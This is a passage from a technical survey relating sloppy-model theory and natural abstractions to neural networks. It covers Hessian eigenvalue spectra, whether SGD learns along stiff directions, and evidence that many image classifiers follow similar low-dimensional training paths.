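They compare this chain with a ring of four spins, which has one coupling between adjacent spins and another between opposite ones. When only spins one and three are visible, the ring reduces to the same one-parameter model as the chain. The chain's parameters do not correspond to the ring's, just as the weights of two network architectures do not correspond, yet the coarse predictions of both systems come from the same family.

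### Reducing a model by moving to its boundary

In these examples physicists knew the simple theory in advance. When they don't, they can look for one at the edges of the model manifold. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Calculate the Fisher matrix at the best available parameter values and find the sloppiest direction.
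2. Follow a geodesic in that direction until the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, which signals an edge of the manifold.
3. Work out which parameters are going to zero or infinity there, and take that limit in the equations. This gives a model with one parameter fewer.
4. Fit the smaller model to the predictions of the original.

One then repeats the procedure until the model is simple enough. The procedure works because a sloppy manifold is thin, so the edge in a sloppy direction is close to the starting point, and the model there makes nearly the same predictions.

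Transtrum's small example is a biological signal A that activates a substance B, which in turn suppresses A:

dA/dt = (1 − A) − k₂AB

dB/dt = k₁A(1 − B)

Both A and B start at zero, and the experimenter observes only A. Along one geodesic, k₁ goes to 0 while k₂ goes to infinity. B then stays close to 0, but its effect on A depends on k₂B, which need not be small. If C = k₂B, the equations become

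dA/dt = (1 − A) − AC

dC/dt = k₁k₂ · A(1 − C/k₂) → kA, where k = k₁k₂

The simplified model replaces the parameters k₁ and k₂ with their product, k₁k₂. It keeps the feedback mechanism but omits the absolute amount of B, because observations of A barely depend on that amount.

The geodesic in the opposite direction leads to another edge, where k₁ goes to infinity. B jumps to 1 immediately, and the model reduces to dA/dt = (1 − A) − k₂A. Both edges approximate the original model, even though B stays near zero at the first edge and is at its maximum at the second. Transtrum concludes that reduced models are not unique, although in his experience the order of the steps has little effect on the final result when a model has many parameters.

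The procedure cut the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 12 and from 29 equations to 6. Transtrum and colleagues report that the smaller model fits the same data, makes the same predictions and is not sloppy. One of its 12 parameters, a ratio built from seven of the original ones, summarises a whole chain of reactions. The procedure also helps with uninterpretable eigenvectors. The sloppiest direction of the growth-factor model starts as a mixture of many parameters, but along the geodesic it turns into a simple one, in which a reaction rate and a saturation constant go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed.

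Transtrum lists artificial neural networks among the models with suitable edges. But the method looks impractical for large networks because it removes only one parameter at a time, each removal requires computing many Fisher matrices, and a person usually has to recognise the limit and simplify the equations.

### Does sloppiness explain why the world is comprehensible?

Transtrum and colleagues generalise from these results to argue that science is possible because the behaviour of complicated systems depends on only a few combinations of their details. If an economy's daily output depended on what everyone had eaten for breakfast, macroeconomics would be hopeless. On this view, simple models succeed in biology and economics for the same reason that the diffusion equation succeeds in physics.

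They also raise a doubt about it, because scientists may choose to study subjects in which human brains already see patterns. Handwritten digits, for instance, vary in only a few main ways, partly because people designed them to be easy to recognise. This would not explain the simplicity of diffusion, which has nothing to do with human brains, but they leave the question open for sciences such as macroeconomics.

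Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, objects that the argument explains at most part of science's success. If a system is sloppy, scientists can expect to find a simple model of it, but the argument does not establish that most real systems are sloppy. The proof about smooth predictions helps by giving a general condition under which models are sloppy. However, it does not explain why so many real systems should satisfy that condition, and it does not cover probabilistic models such as the Ising model.

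This objection is weaker for diffusion, where the ratio of scales explains the sloppiness, than for a cell or an economy, where nobody has identified such a ratio. Freeborn accepts that any scientific explanation of science's success has to stop somewhere, and he thinks asking why systems are sloppy improves on the vaguer question of why science works.

Freeborn's other objection concerns scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true. He argues that sloppiness supports only a minimal realism, about the values of the stiff combinations and some relations between them, so a simple model's success doesn't show that its parts correspond to real things. The meaning of a combination depends on the rest of the model. For example, one parameter in the reduced growth-factor model appears to be the rate of a direct reaction between two proteins, but in the full model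 it summarises a chain of reactions through several other proteins.

Sloppiness makes a model's predictions robust to errors in the sloppy parameters, and to a change of theory as long as the new theory reduces to the same simple model. It does not prevent the model from being replaced by a theory that nobody has thought of yet. Freeborn gives the example of general relativity, which replaced Newton's law of gravity and rests on different assumptions and symmetries, a change that he argues reasoning based on sloppiness could not have anticipated.

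Freeborn's point about meaning applies to Premise 4, though he does not discuss interpretability. Even if two networks shared a stiff combination with the same value, it could play a different role in each.

### What would coarse-graining be in a neural network?

The physics results depend on a specific procedure for discarding detail. Applying them to neural networks requires a counterpart to that procedure, and the obvious candidates are the network's loss, output and depth.

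The loss is the single number that measures a network's error during training. If it were the only quantity observed, the Fisher matrix would have at most one non-zero eigenvalue, whatever the network had learned, so the loss contains too little information to produce a sloppy hierarchy. At a minimum of the loss, even that eigenvalue would be zero, because small changes in the weights would have no first-order effect on the loss.

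A classifier's output probabilities are a better match for the visible spins, since an observer can see them without seeing the network's hidden activity. The Fisher matrix in sloppy model theory already measures how sensitive these outputs are to the parameters. But the comparison also exposes the gap in Premise 3. Interpretability researchers study hidden activity, which a network's outputs do not determine, just as the outer spins in the three-spin chain do not determine the signs of the couplings to the middle one.

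Depth resembles coarse-graining because each layer can discard some of the detail it receives. But a layer discards information about the input, while the hopping calculation concerns information about the parameters. The hopping model also applies the same random rule at every step, which is why the cloud approaches a standard shape. A network's layers usually have different weights, and training can make them preserve a small detail, such as the one stroke that distinguishes two letters. None of the three candidates comes with a ratio of scales like Dt/N² that we could use to calculate the eigenvalues in advance.

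Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, propose a different kind of coarse-graining. They note that most networks lack the notion of distance on which ordinary renormalization relies, so they rank parameters by Fisher information instead. They treat parameters below a chosen cutoff as indistinguishable from their initial values, and either set them to zero or redraw them from the initial distribution. Raising the cutoff gradually removes what the network learned, so training corresponds to the same process in reverse. They prove that, for one special architecture with a single infinitely wide layer, the procedure matches ordinary renormalization of a simple physical field.

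This makes the analogy precise, but it does not explain why networks should be sloppy, because the procedure takes the Fisher values as given. To save computation, it also ranks individual parameters by the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, which can be misleading when changes in one parameter offset changes in another.

### Natural abstractions

A similar idea in AI alignment research concerns concepts instead of parameters. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in the LessWrong entry *Natural Abstraction* (2022), is that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries of this information as their concepts. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of this research, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan distinguish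 the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular kind of redundant information describes those abstractions mathematically.

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides hosted by the Topos Institute, Wentworth reasons much as Machta and colleagues do. One example is the gas law, which replaces the positions and speeds of countless molecules with a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. Another is a list of the strengths of correlations between distant variables, which begin at about 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001 and fall as steeply as many sloppy spectra. Wentworth also argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

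The newest version of the idea is a theorem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂.

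The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, one chunk gives no further information about another chunk far away.

By the theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's if Alice's is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation. This is because both observations contain Alice's latent, and all the information they share must pass through Bob's latent. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can therefore be a function of whatever Bob chooses only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

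The result still holds when there are small errors. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Either batch is almost always enough to tell which side came up more often in the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

This approach has an advantage over sloppy model theory on the question of shared features. It concerns the hidden variables that different agents use, so it directly addresses the gap in Premise 3, and a natural latent such as temperature could itself be a feature.

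However, the theorem's conditions are strict, and many systems have no natural latent. Near the critical point of a magnet, large neighbouring regions remain correlated even when the temperature and field are known. These two quantities therefore do not satisfy mediation, even though they are the ones that stay stiff. The theorem also does not imply that a natural latent has few dimensions. If two long files shared a million random bits and were otherwise independent, all million bits would together form a natural latent.

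A more serious problem is that Bob's latent can determine Alice's without containing anything that resembles it. If Bob memorises every molecule in one chunk of gas, his record determines the temperature, but he may never have calculated it. Similarly, a network could hold enough information to recover a concept without representing the concept as a direction in its activity. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect networks to do more than hold the information. They argue that a system with limited capacity should tend to keep the smallest variable that still links the observations, which is a natural latent. They do not prove that trained networks behave this way.

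## Whether a network's stiff parameter directions are its features

Researchers can directly test Premise 1, that a trained network's predictions depend on only a few combinations of its parameters, by training a network, calculating its eigenvalues and counting the large ones. They can then check whether the stiff directions are related to the features the network has learned.

### The measured eigenvalues

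Most of these studies use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. For this loss, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus a term that depends on the network's remaining errors. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two matrices are equal once the network fits its labels perfectly.

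Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, calculated exact Hessians for small networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were much larger. Adding neurons only added more eigenvalues near zero. They saw the same pattern in networks trained to separate two clouds of points in a plane, where two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest whether the network had 18 parameters or 434. They concluded that the size of the network determines how many eigenvalues are near zero, while the data determine the few large ones.

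A sloppy model's eigenvalues are spread evenly over many powers of ten. The eigenvalues that Sagun and colleagues plotted don't appear to be spread this way, but they used a linear axis, on which an even logarithmic spread can look much the same as what they found. For example, suppose ten eigenvalues start at 1 and each is a tenth of the one before. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, the largest is alone at the right and the other nine are in the lowest tenth.

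Bauer and colleagues trained ResNet20, an image classifier with 20 layers and about 270,000 parameters, until it labelled every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly. They estimated its Fisher matrix from 1,500 samples and plotted the eigenvalues on a logarithmic axis. Ten stiff directions stood apart, matching the number of classes. Below them, the eigenvalues formed a long tail with a density close to 1/λ, so each power of ten contained roughly as many eigenvalues as the next. This is the spread of a classical sloppy model, and it continued across thousands of dimensions.

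During training, moderate eigenvalues became rarer and small ones more common. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the network had to memorise an arbitrary label for each picture, it still reached a perfect fit, but moderate and large eigenvalues became more common. The shape of the spectrum therefore depends on the task as well as the number of parameters.

Full spectra are much harder to obtain for large language models, but the effect of random changes to the weights gives a partial check. A random step of fixed length changes the predictions in proportion to the average eigenvalue. If a network with 270,000 parameters had ten eigenvalues of 1 and the rest were negligible, a random step would have 27,000 times less effect than an equally long step along a stiff direction. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that random changes to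 the weights harm larger models less, but that the loss remains sharp in the worst-case directions at every scale. This suggests that large models also have stiff directions, but it doesn't show how many.

Premise 1 is thus roughly right about the parameter space immediately around a trained network, though the word "few" needs qualifying. Ten directions stand out in ResNet20, but below them there is no natural cutoff, just as there is none in the models from systems biology.

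### Ten directions and thousands of features

An image classifier may use thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or a particular curve, so ten stiff directions cannot correspond to them one to one. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) also found direct evidence that the number of stiff directions depends on the labels. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, they relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even, and the number of large eigenvalues fell from ten to two, although the images were the same and the network still had to tell a 4 from a 9. When they instead shuffled the ten original labels, leaving no real pattern to learn, ten large eigenvalues remained.

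They explain the number with a small model. Suppose that all the examples of class 1 sit at a single point μ₁ and those of class 2 at μ₂, each described by d numbers. A classifier without hidden layers has a weight vector for each class, θ₁ and θ₂, and its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. On this dataset, all that matters is

(θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₂

The model has 2d weights, but only two combinations of them affect the loss. With d = 1,000, the other 1,998 directions are exactly flat. When Gur-Ari and colleagues let the examples scatter slightly around the two points, many of the zero eigenvalues became small and positive, and two large eigenvalues remained. In this model, the stiff directions separate the class averages, and the small eigenvalues reflect variation within each class.

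Features might instead correspond to directions in the tail, where there are enough for thousands of features. One obstacle is that eigenvectors are unstable when their eigenvalues are close together. If 10,000 eigenvalues are spread evenly over eight powers of ten, each is only about 0.2% smaller than the one before, and a slightly different data sample can reorder them and mix their eigenvectors. The eigenvalues in the twelve-isotope decay model were much farther apart.

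Gur-Ari and colleagues saw this instability during training. The space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors soon settled, but the space spanned by the next ten kept changing. Even within the top space, individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly. The top eigenvector also mixed weights from every layer. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale Using Sketched Methods* computed more than 1,000 eigenvectors for networks with over 10 million parameters and found that the top ones concentrate on the larger weights more than chance would predict. This pattern does not identify what any of the eigenvectors detects.

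Stiffness also depends on how common a feature is. The Fisher matrix is an average over inputs, so a parameter combination that affects predictions on only one input in a million has an eigenvalue a million times smaller than one that has the same effect on every input. A language model could have a feature for a single restaurant and use it reliably whenever the name comes up, but the corresponding parameter direction would be extremely sloppy. Ranking features by stiffness therefore partly reproduces a ranking by frequency, which is one of the simple predictors that the theory has to outperform.

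### Exactly flat and nearly flat directions

Some of the eigenvalues near zero are exactly zero, and these have a different explanation. One source is symmetry, as in the rescaling of a neuron's weights. Another is a dead unit, a neuron that outputs zero on every training input. Changing its outgoing weights, or making small changes to its incoming weights, has no effect on the network's output for those inputs.

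A shortage of data also makes some eigenvalues exactly zero. If a network learns from 1,000 pictures in ten classes, each picture supplies at most nine independent probabilities, because the ten must add up to 1. The Fisher matrix then has at most 9,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so a network with 270,000 parameters has at least 261,000 flat directions. The forum post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* adds that there are more flat directions when different examples impose overlapping conditions on the weights. This happens, for instance, if an early layer erases the difference between two pictures, because the network must then treat them alike.

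Bauer and colleagues separate the two kinds of flatness in a simulated network of 100 neurons with 10,000 connections among them. About 9,900 combinations of these connections are redundant, because the output weights can compensate for changes in them. The other 100 have eigenvalues clearly above zero, but these still span roughly five powers of ten, so redundancy does not account for all the sloppiness.

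The difference between a symmetry and a small eigenvalue matters for forecasts about features. Two networks that differ only by a symmetry compute the same function on every possible input. A small eigenvalue depends on the data, as it did with the two thermometers, so two networks that differ along a merely sloppy direction may behave differently on unusual inputs and may have learned different features.

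An eigenvalue of exactly zero is also ambiguous, because it describes only the second derivative. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with this case. A comment on the forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* illustrates it with a model that has one weight and the loss

L(w) = w²ᵏ

For k = 1 the loss is an ordinary parabola. For k = 2 and k = 3 the second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the Hessian is the same for both, even though the minimum is broader for k = 3. The loss stays below one millionth for weights within 0.001 of zero if k = 1, within 0.032 if k = 2, and within 0.1 if k = 3.

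The theory measures this breadth with the learning coefficient λ (not an eigenvalue). The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so here λ = 1/(2k), or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6. An ordinary model with K parameters has λ = K/2, which equals LaMont and Wiggins's learning capacity. A lower coefficient means a broader minimum and, for a Bayesian learner, a simpler model. The coefficient depends on symmetries and on less obvious structures, such as places where two valleys of perfect settings cross.

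Like the learning capacity, the learning coefficient does not pick out directions, which limits its use for the question about features. Its link to ordinary training is also uncertain. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* notes that the theory concerns Bayesian models, and examines on low-dimensional toy landscapes whether gradient descent ends up where the theory would predict.

### Does learning follow the stiff directions?

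Even if stiff directions are not features, a network could still learn mainly along them. Gur-Ari and colleagues examined this by training fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. During training, they measured the fraction of the full gradient's squared length that lay in the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes. This fraction started small and quickly rose to nearly 1.

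They inferred that learning may happen mostly within this tiny space. For a small enough step, the loss falls by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so a step along only the part of the gradient in this space should reduce the loss nearly as much. But they did not train networks this way, and warned that doing so might change the course of training.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran that experiment. They trained a fully connected network on digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 pictures and a transformer on the sentiment of sentences, using between 1,000 and 5,000 examples for each. When the running average of the gradient's share in the top space passed 95%, they split each run into three:

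- The first run continued with ordinary SGD.
- The second kept only the part of each update inside the top space, which they recomputed at every step.
- The third removed that part and kept the rest, which they called the bulk.

The second run stopped making progress, and its loss slowly rose. The third did as well as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of every update. When the runs split, the convolutional network was only about 53% accurate and the transformer about 69%, so the networks had not finished learning.

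Song and colleagues explain the result with a steep valley whose floor slopes gently downhill. Their example is the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At the point x = 0.01, y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so about 99.9% of its length comes from the steep direction x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. With their learning rate of 0.0001, each step without noise shrinks x by 10% and y by only 0.01%. The network soon reaches the valley floor, and nearly all progress after that is along y.

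Random batches keep pushing the weights slightly up the valley's sides, where the gradient points steeply back towards the floor. When Song and colleagues switched from random batches to the full dataset, the gradient's share in the top space quickly fell to about zero, and it returned when they switched back. This is strong evidence that noise caused the alignment in those runs. With large learning rates, the alignment also appears without random batches, because the weights overshoot the floor and bounce from side to side. Even then, updates confined to the top space fail to train the network.

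Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out the effect of noise for quadratic losses. Their reasoning is easiest to follow in a single direction with curvature λ, where the weight is a distance c from its best value, the step size is η and the gradient noise has variance κ². The expected change in the loss is

−ηλ²c² + ½ηλ · η(λ²c² + κ²)

The first term is how much the loss falls from moving towards the best value, and the second is how much it rises from overshooting and noise. Near the valley floor c is almost zero, so the first term is small, while the rise from noise grows with the curvature. Deng and colleagues proved that if the top eigenvalues are far enough above the others, some step sizes make updates in the top space raise the loss while updates in the bulk lower it. The proof does not cover real networks, whose Hessians change as the weights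 move.

Later experiments mostly agree with Song and colleagues. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several copies of a network train separately and periodically average their weights. In *BSFA* (2025), the size of the top-space updates mainly affected how stable training was, while the size of the bulk updates affected how fast it was. The top directions still have some use, however. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained networks on bulk updates from the beginning, and training often became unstable at larger learning rates.

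Researchers now use the same picture, under the name "river valley", to explain how language models train. A high learning rate moves a model quickly down the river but also makes it bounce between the valley's sides, which keeps the loss high. Lowering the rate later stops the bouncing, so the loss falls and the progress down the river becomes visible. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) reports language-model experiments whose results match this account's predictions.

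Gur-Ari and colleagues were therefore right about where the gradient points, but wrong to suspect that most learning happens there. Much of the learning came from long movements along flatter directions, which can change the predictions a great deal even though a short step has little effect. This makes it harder to infer what a network has learned from its few stiffest directions at the end of training.

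The result is weaker evidence against sloppy model theory as a whole. "Bulk" here means every direction except the top two or ten, so it includes many that are stiff compared with the rest of the bulk. These experiments don't rule out that learning depends on a few hundred directions out of hundreds of thousands.

### Using stiff directions to match features between networks

The case for treating stiff directions as features is clearest when a model's output is a weighted sum of functions of the input:

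f(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of fixed functions φᵢ and its loss is squared error. The entries of the Hessian are then the averages of φᵢφⱼ over the data, up to a constant factor. Each unit eigenvector v defines a new function, v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ + …, whose average square is the eigenvalue, up to the same factor. The functions from different eigenvectors are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero. In a deep network, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight takes the place of φᵢ. The forum post *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* accordingly describes the breadth of a minimum in terms of how many independent features a network has and how large they are.

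This supplies the rule Premise 4 lacks for getting from a parameter direction to a property of the input. But the resulting functions need not be features a person would recognise. In the thermometer example, the eigenvectors give the sum and difference of the two readings, not either reading by itself. If the two inputs measured fur and whiskers, which usually occur together, the stiff direction would combine both. Most interpretability researchers would want to find them separately.

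Wentworth proposed an experiment, in a forum discussion of natural abstractions, to test whether such directions carry over between networks. Two networks with different architectures have no weights in common, so he suggested comparing them through their training data. If a network is at a minimum of its loss and the data change by a small amount dx, its best weights shift by dθ, where

H dθ = −(∂²L/∂θ∂x) dx

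and H is the Hessian. One would find the change in the data that shifts the first network's weights along one of its stiffest directions, and then calculate how the same change would shift the second network's weights. If the stiff directions represent shared features, the second shift should also lie along a stiff direction.

One of the other participants expected the directions to match, because networks trained on similar tasks tend to learn similar features. Another suspected that the stiffest direction would only control the network's average output. If every picture had a white background, a network could set that average with an arbitrary combination of white pixels, and nothing would make a second network use the same ones. A third argued that a match would prove little, since two networks that fit the data perfectly already behave almost identically on it.

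Wentworth tried the experiment on a simple MNIST classifier. A few misclassified or barely correctly classified digits dominated all the effects, and the pattern he had hoped to find did not matter much.

This is unsurprising given the mathematics of classification. In a classifier with two classes, an example to which the network gives probability p contributes to the Fisher matrix in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but about 0.001 when p = 0.999, so one borderline example can contribute as much as 250 examples classified with near certainty. Sagun and colleagues had seen a related effect in their clouds of points, where the two large eigenvalues grew as the clouds overlapped and more examples became hard to classify.

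This was one informal trial on a small network, and Wentworth gave no figures, so it is weak evidence against shared stiff directions in general. Still, if the stiff directions of a well-trained classifier depend on a few awkward examples, a new sample with different awkward examples could change them. One participant suggested reweighting the data to reduce the influence of those examples, but Wentworth did not pursue this far.

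Wentworth had more success with small networks that generate images from a short list of numbers. He took two trained networks, found inputs for which they produced approximately the same image, and calculated how each image could change when its input changed slightly. The two networks roughly agreed on the possible changes. The method compares the networks' outputs without using their weights, and Wentworth acknowledged that it did not reveal much about their internals.

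## Networks of different designs follow similar paths in their predictions

If Premise 2 is right, and the data and the task determine what the stiff combinations control, then the predictions of networks with different architectures should change in similar ways as the networks learn. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023, final version 2024), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues recorded the predictions of more than 2,000 image classifiers throughout training.

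### The training runs

Most of the networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. They had six architectures, which differed widely in size and in how well they did on new pictures:

| Architecture | Parameters | Median training error | Median test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3.8 million | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | 0.4 million | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Small ResNet (convolutional) | 0.3 million | 0.6% | 17.6% |
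| Large ResNet (convolutional) | 43.9 million | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 0.6 million | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 9.5 million | 0.3% | 32.7% |

The team also varied the training method. They used ordinary SGD, SGD with a form of momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight. They changed the batch size and learning rate, and trained with and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and randomly cropped and flipped pictures. They ran each combination from ten random starts. Of the 3,120 runs, they dropped 824 that failed to train properly, which left 2,296. Saving each run at about 70 points during training gave 151,407 checkpoints.

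A smaller experiment used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It had 13 runs of three architectures and 792 checkpoints.

Each checkpoint is a point in prediction space, which has nine dimensions for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, or 450,000 in total. Mao and colleagues call one point "ignorance", where every class has the same probability for every picture, and another "truth", where the correct class always has a probability of 1. Networks normally start close to ignorance, and those that train well end close to truth.

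### Measuring the distance between two networks

To compare two checkpoints P and Q, Mao and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over N pictures:

d(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √( pₙ(c) · qₙ(c) )

Here pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities the two networks give to class c for picture n. If the networks agree exactly, the inner sum is 1 and the distance is 0. With two classes, if one network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the inner sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the distance is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

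The distance from a network to truth is half its cross-entropy loss, because only the correct class contributes to the inner sum. With ten classes, the distance from ignorance to truth is ½ log 10 ≈ 1.15.

Many other distances become useless in so many dimensions. The Hellinger distance, for instance, depends on the product of the inner sums over all the pictures. If two networks agree closely, with an inner sum of 0.99 for every picture, the product over 50,000 pictures is about 10⁻²¹⁸, so the distance is almost at its maximum. The Bhattacharyya distance instead averages the negative logarithms of the inner sums, which gives 0.01.

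### Drawing the map

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Mao and colleagues used a variant called intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which starts from the distances between points:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of checkpoints, and put the results in a matrix D.
2. Subtract the mean of each row and each column from D, add back the overall mean, and multiply by −½. Call the result W.
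3. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of W, and rank the eigenvalues by size, ignoring their signs.
4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. Its entries are now the positions of the checkpoints along one coordinate.

The method treats each Bhattacharyya distance as a squared length, but some sets of these lengths do not fit together in ordinary space. For example, suppose a third network gives 0.5 to each class, alongside the two networks that gave 0.9 and 0.1 in opposite orders. The squared length between the first two is 0.511, so a point halfway between them would be at a squared length of 0.128 from each. The third network is at only 0.112 from each, so InPCA uses a coordinate that subtracts 0.016 from the squared length. Such coordinates have negative eigenvalues, and the second-largest eigenvalue in magnitude for the CIFAR-10 checkpoints is negative.

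With all its coordinates, the map reproduces every distance exactly. If it keeps only the first d, its quality is the "explained stress":

1 − √( Σₖ₌d₊₁ Λₖ² / Σₖ Λₖ² )

where Λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue and the upper sum covers the coordinates left out. On CIFAR-10 training pictures, three coordinates captured 76% of the stress and fifty captured 98%. On ImageNet the figures were 84% and 96%. On CIFAR-10 test pictures, which the networks had not seen in training, they were 63% and 95%. The eigenvalues were spread over a wide range, as in a hyper-ribbon.

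Mao and colleagues found a simple interpretation of the first three coordinates. They built a new map from only four points: ignorance, truth, an average of checkpoints from early in training and an average from late in training. After they removed the checkpoints farthest from truth, this map preserved the distances between the rest about as well as the first eight coordinates of the original. The networks therefore roughly follow one curved path, and the leading coordinates mostly describe the line from its start to its end and how it bends.

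### Where the paths differ

Some networks learn faster than others, so comparing two runs after the same number of updates could make identical routes look different. Mao and colleagues instead matched checkpoints by progress. For each checkpoint, they found the nearest point on the shortest route from ignorance to truth and recorded how far along the route that point was, from 0 to 1.

By this measure, architecture separated the paths most. The four convolutional architectures formed one group, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. Optimiser and batch size came second, and weight decay made little difference. Size mattered less than one might expect. The large ResNet has nearly 150 times as many parameters as the small one, but it followed a similar path, only faster.

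Networks that differed only in their random start were typically about 0.05 from their common average, and two different configurations were about 0.15 apart. The distance between ignorance and truth is 1.15. The map treats these distances as squared lengths, so the gap between two configurations is over a third as long as the straight line from ignorance to truth (√(0.15/1.15) is about 0.36).

The paths differed more on test pictures than on training pictures. All the successful networks ended near truth on the training pictures, but on test pictures different architectures made different mistakes, so their paths ended in different places. Fully connected networks and vision transformers each split into two branches, depending on whether they had trained on cropped and flipped pictures. Networks with the same architecture mostly made similar predictions, although fully connected networks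 with test errors of 30% to 40% could disagree strongly.

Some checkpoints were not on the common path. Mao and colleagues counted those at a distance of more than 2 from truth. Ignorance is much closer to truth than that, so these networks were confidently wrong. About 55% of these checkpoints came from networks trained with Adam, mostly late in training. Another 35% or so came from early in runs that used SGD with large batches. About 1,500 stray checkpoints had an error of 90%, no better than guessing, and they came from 370 of the 2,296 runs. More than half of these networks later reached zero training error, so a network can leave the common path and still learn the task. The "same" manifold in the paper's title is too strong a claim for these runs.

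### Starting from the wrong labels

Nearly all the networks started near ignorance, so their paths might have been similar only because they started from the same place. To check, Mao and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 picture a random label, trained AllCNN networks to fit these labels, and then trained the same networks on the correct labels. They used three sets of random labels, with ten random starts for each.

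On their way from the random labels to the correct ones, the networks turned back towards ignorance, coming within 0.1 to 0.5 of it at their closest. A direct route would never have come within 0.83. They joined the usual path at various points, most of them within about three passes through the data. By then they were less than 0.15 from networks that had started normally, and 0.15 is the usual distance between two ordinary configurations.

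On test pictures, the retrained networks came close to the usual path midway through training, but then left it and finished with a higher test error. Fitting the random labels had a lasting effect that was not visible in the networks' predictions on the training pictures. The experiment used only one architecture and one training method, so it is unclear whether other networks would rejoin the path as quickly.

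### How much the low dimension shows

The team had excluded most runs that failed, and every successful run must go from near ignorance to near truth. This shared start and end make a low-dimensional result more likely, whatever happens in between. The first coordinate mostly tracks a checkpoint's distance from truth, so much of the agreement along it just reflects that all these networks learned the task.

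The stress measure also makes the result look stronger than it is. It squares the eigenvalues, so a few large patterns far outweigh many small ones. Suppose half of the variation between checkpoints lay along one shared direction, and the other half was divided equally among 2,296 directions, one for each run. In ordinary PCA, the shared direction would explain 50% of the variance, but the explained stress would be about 98%. By a stricter measure, which adds up the errors in the distances themselves, ten coordinates reproduced only 56% of the distances on test pictures.

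Even random motion can look low-dimensional. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long random walk in a very high-dimensional space, the k-th principal component captures 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components capture 83%, although the walk has no preferred direction. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which applies PCA jointly to the training paths of many small transformers, cites this result in a warning about PCA of time series.

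This objection is stronger against a single run than against thousands. Independent random walks go in different directions, so adding more of them reduces the share of the variance that a few components can capture. Mao and colleagues saw this in the networks' weights, where the variance captured by the top few components fell in proportion as they added random starts. But when they analysed all the runs together, the predictions of the same kinds of network remained low-dimensional, so the runs must have had something in common beyond the smoothness of each path.

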